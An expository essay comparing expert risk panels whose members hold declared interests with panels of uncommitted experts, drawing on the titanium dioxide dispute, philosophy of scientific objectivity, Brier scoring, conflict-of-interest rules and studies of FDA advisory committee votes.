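# Experts with declared interests or experts with no views: which give more reliable scientific risk judgements

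## Disputed risks, two kinds of panel, and what a reliable judgement is

A risk review assesses how likely and how severe a harm is, for someone who must decide what to do about it. Governments commission risk reviews before licensing a drug or permitting a pesticide, and companies commission them before selling a product. When scientists disagree about the risk, whoever is responsible for the review usually convenes a panel of experts and has to choose what sort of people to invite. A mixed-interest panel has members whose declared interests or views conflict with one another. For example, a toxicologist who consults for the manufacturer may sit beside one who has called for a ban. A no-view panel has members who have no financial interest in the question and have stated no position on it. The same choice arises for the most capable AI models, since many of the people who know those models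 best work for the companies that sell them.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the regulation of chemicals. In the National Academy of Sciences' *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which the US Congress requested and which appeared in 1983, a committee separated risk assessment from risk management. Assessors work out from the evidence what exposure does to people's health. Managers then weigh the possible regulations, with cost and politics in view, and pick one. A risk review is assessment in this sense, and the committee divided the work into four steps:

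- hazard identification, in which assessors determine whether the substance causes the harm at all;
- dose-response assessment, which relates the size of the dose to the probability of the harm;
- exposure assessment, an estimate of how much of the substance people take in;
- risk characterisation, a statement of the nature and often the size of the risk, with its uncertainty.

In the National Academies' *Science and Decisions*, "risk" can mean a hazard, a probability, a consequence, or a combination of probability and severity, so two panels can reach different judgements because they have answered different questions.

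### Why the evidence rarely settles a disputed risk

Competent panels can disagree sharply about the same substance, as they did about titanium dioxide, a white food colouring labelled E171 in Europe. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) could not rule out that its particles damage DNA. EFSA's experts therefore set no acceptable daily intake (the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk) and no longer considered the additive safe, according to EFSA's public question-and-answer page, *Titanium dioxide*. British regulators asked two of their own committees whether they agreed. Food Safety News' *UK disagrees with EU position on titanium dioxide* (2022) reports that the Committee on Mutagenicity (COM) questioned the quality of the dataset and of some of the studies EFSA had used, and thought the evidence allowed no definitive conclusion about DNA damage.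 The Committee on Toxicity (COT) concluded that titanium dioxide in current British diets was unlikely to pose a health risk, in its *Statement on the Safety of Titanium dioxide (E171) as a Food Additive* (2024).

JECFA, an international committee that advises the UN's food and health agencies, agreed with the British position. It found no convincing evidence that the additive damages DNA, according to Quality Assurance Magazine's *JECFA risk assessment of titanium dioxide released*. It also kept its earlier ruling that the additive needs no numerical limit. Food Safety Magazine's *FAO/WHO Assess Safety of Titanium Dioxide, 21 Other Food Additives* gives the additive's low absorption from food as a reason.

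Part of this comes from studies of uneven quality, and part from applying results from one setting to another. Toxicologists usually give animals large doses, because small ones would produce too few tumours to count in any affordable number of animals, but regulators want to know how small doses affect people. Somebody has to choose a mathematical curve to estimate the risk at small doses from the results at large ones. According to *Introduction to Symposium*, an essay on the place of risk assessment in law, the Academy identified nearly fifty common components of an assessment at which the assessor must choose among several plausible scientific judgements. The 1983 committee thought the basic problem was sparse and uncertain knowledge, and that it had no ready solution.

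The philosopher Helen Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, gives a more general reason. Data count for or against a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, most of which scientists rely on without stating. For example, tumours in rats exposed to a substance are good evidence about people only if human bodies handle the substance roughly as rats' bodies do.

Even people who read the evidence identically can reach different verdicts, because they want different amounts of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* traces this point to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who argued in 1953 that some chance of error always remains, so that a scientist who accepts or rejects a hypothesis must weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. Whoever calls a dangerous additive safe makes people ill, and whoever calls a safe one dangerous destroys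 a useful product. Nothing in the data fixes the exchange rate between the two. EFSA's "cannot be ruled out" and COT's "unlikely" may in fact both be true, since a person who put the chance of harm at 5% could sign either sentence. (The panels did differ over the evidence as well, and COM complained that EFSA's wording was "not helpful" for explaining the risk to the public.)

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should stop accepting and rejecting hypotheses and report only the evidence and the probabilities. This suits risk reviews fairly well, because the official who receives a probability can then decide how much risk to tolerate. But scientists still have to make judgements to reach that probability. The philosopher Heather Douglas studied a series of experiments on dioxin in rats and found that experts disagreed considerably about whether tissue samples were cancerous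 or benign. Pathologists had to classify those samples before anyone could compute a probability from them, and one who fears underestimating the risk may classify the doubtful samples differently from one who does not.

### Twelve people and one additive

An invented case helps distinguish the two kinds of panel. A food additive has been on sale for twenty years, and animal studies of it conflict. A regulator asks twelve people to estimate, as a percentage, the probability that the additive causes bowel cancer in people who eat it in ordinary amounts.

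Suppose the regulator convenes a mixed-interest panel. Six members have worked for manufacturers and answer around 10, and six have published warnings about the additive and answer around 50. The average is 30. Now suppose the regulator instead convenes a no-view panel of twelve toxicologists, statisticians and cancer specialists who have never worked on the additive. Their answers are scattered between 20 and 40, and the average is again 30. A regulator who sees only the averages cannot tell the panels apart, although the reasons for doubting each average are quite different.

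Critics worry that experts with interests may slant their answers, knowingly or not. The Scientist's *Conflicts of interest at Federal agencies* describes a report by the campaign group CSPI on committees of the National Academies. The group judged that nearly half of the panels had too many scientists with industry ties and too few with opposing ties to balance them. Merrill Goozner, who directed the project, conceded that the Academies consistently produce "pretty good reports". He was concerned about subtler matters, such as how much dioxin is toxic. One would expect slanting on such questions, where experts choose among defensible numbers, but a campaign group's count of ties cannot show that any number changed.

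The worry about uncommitted experts is that they do not know enough. In a report on the panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, observed that drug and device makers had turned increasingly to academic researchers to develop and test their products, so many of the experts the agency wanted already had affiliations with the firms it regulates. Scientists can also acquire a link without seeking one. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas et al., 2005) counts those whose university or research centre takes industry money. A rule that excludes everyone with a tie will exclude some of the people who ran the studies. Goozner disputed how much expertise this would lose, and believed that scientists without conflicts could do a comparable job. Requiring experts to have no stated position may lose more expertise than requiring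 them to have no money at stake, because a scientist who has worked on an additive for ten years has usually published an opinion of it.

In medical panels, knowledge can be hard to separate from interest. *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* (Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues, 2016) describes a comparison of two panels that rated spinal manipulation for low back pain, one drawn from several disciplines and the other from a single specialty. Panelists who used the procedure rated it as appropriate for more conditions than those who did not. This may be because they knew better what it can do or because they earned their living from it, and we cannot tell from the ratings alone.

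Real panels seldom fit entirely into one kind or the other. When COM discussed titanium dioxide in February 2024, one member declared that he had chaired a subgroup on it at an outside institute, and the committee did not consider this a conflict. According to the minutes (COM, 2024), it also let members associated with makers of products containing titanium dioxide, such as pharmaceuticals, take part in the discussion.

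### Four things that go by the name of reliability

People who call a panel "reliable" or "objective" may mean any of four properties, and a panel can have one without the others.

A judgement is more accurate the closer it is to the truth. If the additive does cause bowel cancer, a panel that gave that a 60% probability was more accurate than one that gave it 20%.

A regulator could check agreement between panels by putting the same question to a second panel of twelve similar people. If the first panel says 30 and the second says 70, the answer depended on who was on the panel. Agreement is much easier to test than accuracy, and researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have tested it. In their method, nine experts rate a medical procedure from 1 to 9 for each type of patient, see how the others rated it, discuss the differences and rate again. The first formal test of reproducibility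 used three parallel panels on hysterectomy and coronary revascularisation. The ratings varied much less than the decisions of physicians acting alone, although that is a low bar. Coulter and colleagues add that other kinds of expert panel lack a comparable body of research. Coulter works at RAND, so this is partly a comparison with competitors.

Agreement between two panels does not prove that their judgements are accurate, because panels from the same profession may have learned the same mistake. Early users of thermometers faced a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the historian Hasok Chang, describes how early experimenters had no independent way to know the true temperature, so they preferred air thermometers, which agreed with one another better than other types did. That agreement did not show whether air thermometers were the best at tracking real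 temperature.

A panel's judgement is free from interest-driven error if no member would have answered differently with different financial interests or loyalties. A member who answers 10 and consults for the manufacturer passes this test if she would have answered 10 without the contract. A member with no stake passes automatically but may still be badly wrong. Outsiders can rarely observe directly whether a member passes. Douglas allows a scientist's values to influence how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence. But a scientist who fears one kind of mistake may choose a statistical model that tends to avoid it, and Douglas's critics ask whether that scientist is being prudent or reasoning towards a conclusion already held.

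Officials have good reason to care about public trust, the confidence that other people place in the result. In *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees*, Daval and Kesselheim (2023) recount that the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine for emergency use against COVID-19 in March 2020 without convening a committee, and many people attributed the decision to political pressure. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab although no member of its committee had voted in favour, which caused an outcry unprecedented in the agency's history. The 1983 committee had already warned, when discussing the separation of science from policy, that an assessment loses credibility when people see economic or political aims shaping its interpretation of the science. But trust depends on what people can see, so they may trust a panel whose members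 declare no conflicts of interest even when its judgement is wrong.

Strictly speaking, reliability covers accuracy and agreement. Avoiding errors caused by experts' interests matters mainly because it makes judgements more accurate, while whether anyone acts on them depends on trust.

### Scoring a probability

Accuracy sounds hard to define for an answer like "30%", which no single outcome can refute. Forecasters have two standard tools for it.

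The first is calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, among all the occasions on which she says 20%, the event happens about one time in five, and likewise for every other figure she uses. The other tool, the Brier score, takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier and grades each forecast separately. Count the outcome as 1 if the harm occurs and 0 if it does not, subtract the forecast, and square the result:

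Brier score = (outcome − forecast)²

Lower scores are better. If the additive proves harmful, a forecast of 20% scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and a forecast of 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it proves harmless, the same forecasts score 0.04 and 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

Calibration alone is not enough, because a person can be well calibrated without knowing anything about the case at hand. If 20 of 100 additives are harmful, a forecaster who says 20% for each one is perfectly calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.16. A better-informed forecaster says 80% for twenty of them, of which 16 prove harmful, and 5% for the other eighty, of which 4 do. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average score is 0.07. The difference measures her knowledge of particular additives, which critics suspect an uncommitted panel lacks.

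The Brier score also penalises shading. Suppose the evidence on a question warrants a probability of 30%. An expert who says 30% can expect an average score of 0.21, while one who shades the answer down to 10% can expect a worse average of 0.25. The difference is small, and luck outweighs it on any single question, since the harm fails to occur seven times in ten and the shaded answer then gets the better score. If every question were of this type and independent of the others, the gap would take roughly 80 resolved questions to reach two standard errors and so stand out clearly from chance.

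No panel on food additives has judged 80 questions that were later resolved, and many have judged none. A cancer can take decades to appear. A small rise in a common disease is hard to see in national statistics, and people who eat one additive also eat hundreds of others. If the regulator bans the substance, the exposure that might have answered the question ends. Meanwhile, panels produce more judgements. COM (2024) reports that EFSA evaluated titanium dioxide in 2016, 2019 and 2021, and COT lists later reviews by Health Canada, the food standards agency of Australia and New Zealand, and JECFA. None of these reviews is an outcome that could be used to score the others. Even if the outcome were known, a regulator could not score "unlikely" or "cannot be ruled out", because neither is a number.

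The answer is sometimes clearer for drugs. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks, after an estimated 38,000 deaths. Such cases are too few to compare the two kinds of panel, so researchers use proxies for the truth. Policy & Medicine, a blog, describes a study in which James Cooper and Joseph Golec compared the votes of FDA committees with the agency's final decisions and with movements in stock prices. Committees that included members with conflicts of interest (roughly, interests that could distort a judgement that should be impartial) matched both measures more often than committees without them. This result is hard to interpret, because stock prices are only forecasts and the FDA reads its committees' advice before it decides. By Daval and Kesselheim's figures, the agency's decisions agreed with that advice in 78% of cases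 between 2008 and 2015, so a match between vote and decision may reflect a committee's influence as much as its accuracy.

### The detached individual and the critical community

Because there is so little direct evidence of accuracy, people arguing about panels rely heavily on general ideas of what makes science objective. On one familiar account, individual scientists are objective to the extent that they keep their wishes, loyalties, and moral and political values out of how they gather and weigh evidence. Few defenders of this ideal think anyone attains it fully, but it implies that regulators should look for people who have little to set aside, which favours the no-view panel.

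Longino thinks that this looks for objectivity in the wrong place. If all reasoning from data depends on background assumptions, and scientists mostly do not notice their own, then a person with no stake in the additive still brings the assumptions of her training, and no amount of personal honesty will reveal them to her. Other people can. Longino therefore treats objectivity as a property of a community, which has it to the degree that its members can criticise one another effectively. She sets four conditions:

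- There are recognised venues for criticism.
- The community takes criticism up, which is to say that people respond to it and sometimes change their minds.
- Members share public standards by which they can judge whether a criticism is a good one, and those standards are themselves open to challenge.
- Intellectual authority is equal among qualified members, in a "tempered" form.

On this account, a mixed-interest panel is attractive because the manufacturer's consultant has strong reason to look for flaws in studies that show harm, and the campaigner in studies that show none. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, reads Longino as saying that a diversity of investigators is the way to make scientific knowledge objective.

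That support depends, though, on members responding to criticism. A member whose employer pays for a position may be an excellent critic of everyone else but unable to give ground. The panel then has a venue for criticism but no uptake. Balancing opposed members also doesn't make the midpoint between their views true. The average of 10 and 50 is 30 whatever the studies show, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats Max Weber's point that a position gains no evidential support from lying in the middle.

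*Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) opens its discussion of Longino with the South African president Thabo Mbeki, whose public doubts about the cause of AIDS drew attention to a handful of scientists who denied the role of HIV. If objectivity requires that critics be heard, someone must decide whether these critics qualify for a seat. Longino's condition of shared standards partly answers this, since dissenters who never respond to evidence are not taking up criticism either. But someone must still apply the standards, and Longino does not claim that social criticism guarantees a correct result.

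Longino's own chapter also gives a reason to doubt that opposed interests are the right sort of diversity. She argues that assumptions shared by every member of a community escape criticism, and may even grow stronger by surviving it. The consultant and the campaigner on the additive panel disagree about the answer, but they may have trained in the same laboratories and may both take for granted that a two-year study in rats is the proper test, and neither has a motive to question it. Longino's remedy is criticism from outside the community, which on this panel could well come from a statistician who has never held a view on the additive.

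## Interest, view, bias and conflict of interest

A regulator choosing toxicologists for a panel on an additive could ask each candidate what she earns from the manufacturer, what she has published about the additive, and whether her past estimates have tended to run high or low. The first question is about her interests, the second about her views, and the third about bias, but people often call a worrying answer to any of them a "conflict of interest".

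An interest is something a person or their employer stands to gain or lose from the review's conclusion. A view is a position on the disputed question that the person has already stated or published. A bias is a systematic lean in judgement, whatever its cause. A conflict of interest arises when someone with a duty to judge impartially has an interest, usually financial, that might distort their judgement.

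Most combinations of these occur, except a conflict without an interest, which the definition rules out. A dentist who owns shares in the manufacturer has an interest, but he has no conflict if nobody has asked him to judge the additive, and he may have no view on it. A retired toxicologist with no money at stake may have published the view that the additive is probably harmless, and that view is not a bias if the evidence supports it. A pathologist who learned to call every doubtful cell cancerous will overcount tumours in rats, so she has a bias even if she has never heard of the additive. A panel member who consults for the manufacturer has a conflict even if she has published nothing and would give the same answer without the fee.

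### Thompson's definition

Medicine still mostly relies on the definition of conflict of interest that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave in *Understanding financial conflicts of interest* (1993). He defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary interest. The primary interest follows from the professional's duties, and for a member of a risk panel it is an accurate judgement of the risk. Secondary interests include fees, promotion, prestige and loyalty to friends. Thompson thought these were usually legitimate in themselves.

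*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on medicine, builds on Thompson's work and concludes that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. Saying that a toxicologist has a conflict of interest is therefore a judgement about her situation and implies nothing about her honesty.

Experts often reply that they would never let a fee sway them, or that critics should judge the decision and ignore the fee. The committee rejected the first reply because outsiders usually cannot tell what motivated a decision that consists of many small judgements, and a serious attempt to find out would invade people's privacy. It rejected the second because most people affected by a decision cannot assess it, and those who can may not be able to until the damage is done. The committee's reasoning seems right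 for risk reviews, since regulators can rarely check them against outcomes.

The committee also explained that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, and therefore to regulate fairly, than ambition or friendship, and because companies exert influence mainly by paying people, since they cannot award scientific prizes. It did not claim that money corrupts people more than ambition or friendship does.

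Akl, Hakoum and colleagues (2022), in *A framework is proposed for defining, categorizing, and assessing conflicts of interest*, analysed 23 published definitions and replaced "primary interest" with the plainer "duty". Their definition covers past, current and expected interests. They cite a study of 26 cancer and blood specialists who had reviewed drugs for the FDA and then left, 15 of whom went on to work or consult for drug companies. The hope of such a job might have affected the specialists' reviews, although the figure cannot show that it did.

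Some ethicists doubt that interests come in a fixed order of priority. Wiersma, Kerridge and Lipworth (2025), in *Understanding “interests”*, point out that doctors have obligations to patients, hospitals, students and their own children, and must weigh them case by case. They cite the philosopher Christopher Mayes's example of an Australian fertility company whose code of conduct made the company and its shareholders its doctors' primary responsibility. This objection is weak for outside members of a risk panel, because the regulator appointed them for a single task, but stronger for employees assessing their own employer's product, who arguably also have a duty of loyalty to the employer.

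### The National Academies' rules

Staff who appoint committees need definitions that they can apply to a particular candidate. The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence for Committees* (2021) provides them for committees that advise on national and international problems. A candidate has a disqualifying conflict if any of the following is true:

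- She, her spouse or partner, or her dependent child has a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably".
- She currently works for an organisation with such an interest, or gives it paid advice.
- She currently represents such an organisation, serves as its expert witness or sits on its board, whether or not it pays her.
- Such an organisation currently funds her research, unless it awarded the money on merit and placed no restrictions on how she conducts or publishes the work.

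Assets worth less than $15,000 and diversified mutual funds do not count, but income of any amount does. A toxicologist who owns $14,000 of the manufacturer's shares could therefore serve, while one who currently advises the manufacturer for $300 a year could not. The rule may be stricter for income partly because a fee comes with a relationship that either side can end.

The Academies make an exception if a conflict is unavoidable, meaning they could not find anyone else available with the required expertise and no conflict. They must then disclose the conflict on their website and in the committee's report.

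Past relationships do not disqualify anyone, but members must disclose those that ended within the past five years. A consultant who stopped working for the manufacturer last month falls under the same rule as one who stopped four years ago, but Akl and colleagues would treat the more recent fee as the greater risk. Members must also disclose any public statement from the past five years in which they took a position on a central issue, and any ties to organisations that have taken such a position.

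The Academies treat views much more leniently than financial interests. They may appoint someone with strong views, although they may then need to add members with contrasting views. They should not appoint someone who is closed to new learning that could change her views. The policy contains no test for this, and few candidates would admit to being closed-minded. *Our Study Process*, an older National Academies guide, went further and said that members are "expected to have points of view".

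Under these rules, the Academies would exclude from the invented additive panel anyone who currently works for a manufacturer or takes fees from one. They could keep all six members who had published warnings, provided that those members had no such ties and were open to persuasion. If the Academies stopped there, the panel would be stacked, with most members leaning the same way. To avoid this, they would need to find people who think the additive is safe and who currently take no money from its makers, such as former consultants.

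The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the British health service, classifies opinions differently. It counts a clear opinion reached through one's own research as a "personal non-pecuniary interest", along with public statements that could reasonably seem to prejudice a member's reading of the evidence. *Managing Conflicts of Interest*, a study of NICE's guideline programme, reproduces these definitions. Under them, a scientist who has written an article against the additive would declare it as an interest, rather than list it as a publication as in Washington.

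### Can a published opinion be a conflict of interest?

In 2005 a Scottish judge ruled against the claimant in *McTear v Imperial Tobacco*, a case about smoking. He thought that the company's well-paid expert witnesses were less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had devoted their careers to the research. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, open with this judgment as an example of the thinking that they oppose. They accept that beliefs, training and experience influence scientists. They deny that these influences are conflicts of interest, and offer three rules of thumb for telling the difference:

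- A person can, at least in theory, eliminate a conflict. An investigator can sell her shares but cannot undo her training, and if withdrawal is the only remedy, the interest belongs to her professional role or identity.
- A conflict pushes in a consistent direction. Sponsored research tends to favour the sponsor, whereas a scientist who wants fame may find it on either side of a dispute.
- A conflict can spread far beyond one person. The tobacco industry's money distorted a whole body of research on secondhand smoke.

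They also think the wider label does harm. If every belief counts as a conflict of interest, conflicts seem too common for anyone to do more than declare them, and people look less closely at financial interests.

Several researchers who study how to write medical guidelines disagree, among them Gordon Guyatt of McMaster University and Elie Akl of the American University of Beirut. Guyatt said in Healthy Debate's *Managing conflicts of interest in research* (2012) that intellectual conflicts are "completely ubiquitous", and that scientists get very attached to their ideas even when no money is involved. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* defines these conflicts in the usual way, as academic activities that could attach a person to a specific point of view and so unduly affect a particular recommendation. For example, a panellist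 who ran one of the trials under review probably believes its result and would like others to believe it too.

The dispute over a word is partly about whether views belong on the panel at all. Bero and Grundy would keep opinionated experts and include opposing perspectives. Guyatt, Akl and others helped to design a policy for an American guideline on blood clots that barred panellists from decisions on which they had a serious intellectual or financial conflict.

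The rule of thumb that a person can eliminate a conflict of interest describes the available remedies, but not how far the interest distorts judgement. Some financial interests also fail this test, because a consultant cannot undo having received a fee last year. Bero and Grundy accept that personal relationships can be conflicts, although they admit that ending one is usually an extreme measure. An organisation can often deal with an opinion without removing the person who holds it. *Non-financial conflicts of interest in medicine* (Van Beersel Krejčíková, Korfitsen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. An author who worked on a study that is eligible for a review may not help to select or grade that study, but may do other work on the review. The rule of thumb does capture a difference in fairness, because an expert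 chooses to take a fee but cannot do research for long without forming opinions.

Bero and Grundy's claim about direction is true of ambition in general but false of most individuals. Nobody can predict which way a love of fame will bias a scientist picked at random. But if she has written three papers arguing that the additive causes cancer, her attachment to them will predictably bias her towards that conclusion. The claim is stronger for a whole panel, because opposing opinions may partly cancel out, while a manufacturer's money biases everyone who receives it in the same direction. But members of one profession may share an opinion, in which case their biases won't cancel out. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues report that the manuscript of the EXCEL trial, which compared stents with heart bypass surgery, played down a higher death rate among stent patients. The surgeon who chaired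 the surgical committee resigned over it. A stent manufacturer paid for the trial, so we can't separate the effect of professional loyalty from that of money.

Sponsorship can affect far more studies than one person's belief can. This matters a great deal for the evidence a panel reads, but less for the choice of members, because a single member's judgement can change the result of a panel of twelve, whatever shaped that judgement.

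Bero and Grundy's worry that the label "non-financial" hides money has some direct support. Grundy compiled a handout for Cochrane on what people call non-financial conflicts, which includes industry-sponsored meals, consulting for drug companies below the reporting threshold, and the income a doctor earns from a particular procedure. Officials can also use the label selectively. Bero and Grundy cite an analysis of FDA committees from which the agency had removed experts over intellectual conflicts. Every removal preceded a decision that favoured industry, and the agency had removed nobody for supporting a product. This is evidence of how the FDA applied the idea, and opinions could still distort judgement on both sides. Akl and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend more caution with non-financial interests than with financial ones.

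The guideline researchers' case depends on the premise that publishing a position makes it harder for its author to judge new evidence. In *Considering intellectual, in addition to financial, conflicts of interest proved important*, Akl, El-Hachem and colleagues counted declarations for the blood-clot guideline. Of 102 panellists, 37 had a serious intellectual conflict and no serious financial one on at least one recommendation. A rule covering only financial conflicts would have let those 37 take part in decisions from which the policy barred them. But the count depends on the policy's definition of a conflict, and it cannot show that any of the 37 would have judged badly.

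Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues recall an extreme case. The obstetrician William McBride, who had discovered that thalidomide causes birth defects, became convinced that another drug, Debendox, did so too, and falsified data to prove it. They nevertheless describe the general evidence on non-financial interests as limited, consisting of a few observational studies that researchers have rarely replicated. Reverse causation is a particular difficulty, since a scientist who defends a position she once published may do so because the evidence for it was strong and still is, rather than because she published it.

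Publishing a view can create an interest if the author's reputation, citations or future grants come to depend on it, although the view itself is not an interest. An expert whose career rests on the additive being harmful has much more to lose than one who has only signed an open letter, and the 2009 committee counted professional advancement and recognition among secondary interests. It therefore seems reasonable to ask both whether an expert has a position and how much she would lose if it proved wrong.

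### Six hard cases

A radiologist judging breast screening would have a conflict of interest under the Academies' rules if she owned or worked for a clinic that charges for each scan, because a recommendation to screen fewer women would cost the clinic money. This would be true even if no manufacturer paid her. A radiologist on a fixed salary at a public hospital may have no financial stake. But she has spent years finding tumours early and seldom learns which of them would never have caused harm, so she could sincerely overrate screening, which would be a bias without a financial interest.

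**A toxicologist on a public grant** has no disqualifying conflict if the funder has no money at stake, and the Academies disregard unrestricted merit-based research support anyway. Yet a finding that the additive is harmless might end demand for her research. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* repeats a warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory will probably resist the idea that there is nothing to find in their field. Her stake in future research is an expected interest in Akl's sense. It is also indirect, and the "directly and predictably" test would usually miss it because nobody can say in advance which grants a panel's conclusion will affect.

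Suppose a vaccine critic is paid to testify as an expert witness for people seeking compensation from a manufacturer, and the committee's conclusion could directly affect their claim. The Academies would exclude her from the committee while this work continues, even if she testified for free. They would exclude the manufacturer's witness for the same reason. Van Beersel Krejčíková and colleagues classify beliefs that no scientific reasoning could change as ideological. If her beliefs are of this kind, she also fails the openness requirement. If not, she could serve after the case ends, but would have to disclose this work for five years.

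If an AI engineer owns shares in her employer and the panel is assessing its model, her job alone disqualifies her. Leaving the company would not be enough if she kept shares worth $15,000 or more. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, so the conflict may be harder to eliminate than Bero and Grundy's example suggests. She would still have a conflict on Thompson's definition even if she believed the model was dangerous and said so against her own interest. The Academies might appoint her anyway if nobody outside the company had the necessary knowledge.

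Suppose an AI safety researcher's work is funded by a charitable foundation that believes the danger from AI is great and has no investments that the panel's conclusion would affect. The Academies would probably find no disqualifying conflict. She would have to disclose the funding because the foundation has taken a public position, unless it awarded the money on merit and without restrictions. But she may expect to lose her income if she concludes that the danger is small, and the Academies' rules may not cover this risk because they mainly concern whether the funder stands to gain money. Her situation fits all three of Bero and Grundy's rules of thumb: she could in theory find another funder, the pressure runs in a predictable direction, and one foundation may support many researchers. However, she may have sought out this funder because she already believed the danger was great, so the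 grant may not have changed her judgement.

A statistician new to the subject is the ideal member of a no-view panel, but he can still be biased. If he was trained to distrust any study without random assignment, he will discount most of the human evidence on a food additive, because scientists can rarely test additives in long randomised trials. He may also hope that the regulator will invite him again, which Akl and colleagues mention as a possible influence on panel votes. The blood-clot guideline gave the main responsibility to experts in research methods like him. *Methodologists and context experts disagreed regarding managing conflicts of interest* reports that, in interviews before the work began, these experts and the specialists in the subject held different opinions of the policy.

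### No view, or no stated view

The statistician's case raises the question of whether a competent expert can have no view. A regulator can check whether an expert has published a position much more easily than what she thinks. A toxicologist who has followed the research on the additive for ten years without writing about it will almost certainly have an opinion, and if she says she cannot give even a rough probability, we might doubt that she has understood it. In a remark quoted by a reader of Healthy Debate, Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, observes that experts can refuse a financial tie but cannot get rid of their prejudgements or easily disclose them.

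Newcomers also have starting assumptions. Before reading any studies, the statistician might put the probability of harm at 5% because he believes most additives on the market are safe. He has given this estimate little thought, but it will affect how much evidence he needs to raise it to 50%.

In practice, a panel "without views" is one whose members have not stated their views. Such a panel may still be worth having, because a member who has never taken a public position can change her mind without embarrassment. But the regulator cannot see which way she leans, so it cannot choose anyone to balance her. It could ask each member for a private estimate of the risk, as a percentage, before the first meeting. If all twelve answered 5%, the regulator would at least know that they had started in agreement.

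## How far interests shift experts' judgements

Rules that keep a manufacturer's consultants off a panel are based on the assumption that a fee changes an expert's conclusions. Researchers have tested this mostly in medicine, where experts declare who pays them and then publish recommendations or vote in public.

In *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020) looked for every study up to February 2020 that compared how experts with and without conflicts of interest judged drugs and medical devices. They found 21 and published the results in the *BMJ* and as a Cochrane review.

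Each result is a relative risk, where 1 would mean that documents with and without conflicts recommended the product equally often. The overall figure for financial conflicts was 1.26, so if 50 of every 100 documents without conflicts recommended a drug, about 63 of every 100 with conflicts would do so. The 95% confidence interval in the table is roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well.

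| Type of document | Studies | Documents | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 4 | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 4 | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces, such as editorials | 4 | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 4 | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four types together | – | – | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

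All the estimates are above 1, but the interval for each type of document includes 1, so the results for any one type are compatible with conflicts making no difference. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, whose authors often criticise guidelines over conflicts, acknowledges for this reason that the size of the influence is uncertain. The combined interval excludes 1, but the reviewers had not planned that calculation in advance.

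More seriously, 15 of the 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as covering different drugs for different patients. Suppose a new cancer drug works unusually well and almost everyone who understands it helped to run the manufacturer's trials. Guidelines on it will be favourable and will have many authors with conflicts of interest, even if no author's fee influenced the text.

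The reviewers found only one study of a non-financial interest. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast screening (relative risk 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). This estimate is larger than the one for financial interests, but it rests on 12 guidelines and is compatible with no effect. Like the comparison of panels on spinal manipulation, it cannot separate the effect of income from that of training.

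Cochrane's *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* advises patients and doctors to rely mainly on guidelines and reviews whose authors have no financial conflicts. This caution is sensible, but the reviewers measured how favourable the recommendations were, not whether they were right.

### Votes on FDA committees

Comparing votes on the FDA's advisory committees avoids part of the problem with comparing documents, because members with and without industry ties hear the same evidence about a drug at the same meeting. An official reads out the members' declared interests at the start of each meeting, and researchers can find the votes in the transcript.

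*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) covers all 221 meetings of the FDA's drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict, but the agency recused members in only 1% of cases. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little about these interests.

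The researchers could analyse yes-or-no votes on a particular product at only 76 of the meetings. When they recounted without the votes of anyone with a conflict, the margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4, and no majority was reversed. Part of the change at the 31 meetings is arithmetic rather than evidence of bias, because up to half of the votes were unanimously in favour. If a committee votes 12 to 0 and three members have conflicts, removing them cuts the margin from 12 to 9 even though everybody agreed.

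The researchers then compared individual members at meetings where the vote was split. Members with any industry tie were 1.10 times as likely to support the drug as members without one (interval 1.03 to 1.17). This ratio compares members with one another and does not directly measure meeting outcomes, although Lurie and colleagues describe it as a 10% greater likelihood, for each conflicted person, that the meeting would favour the drug.

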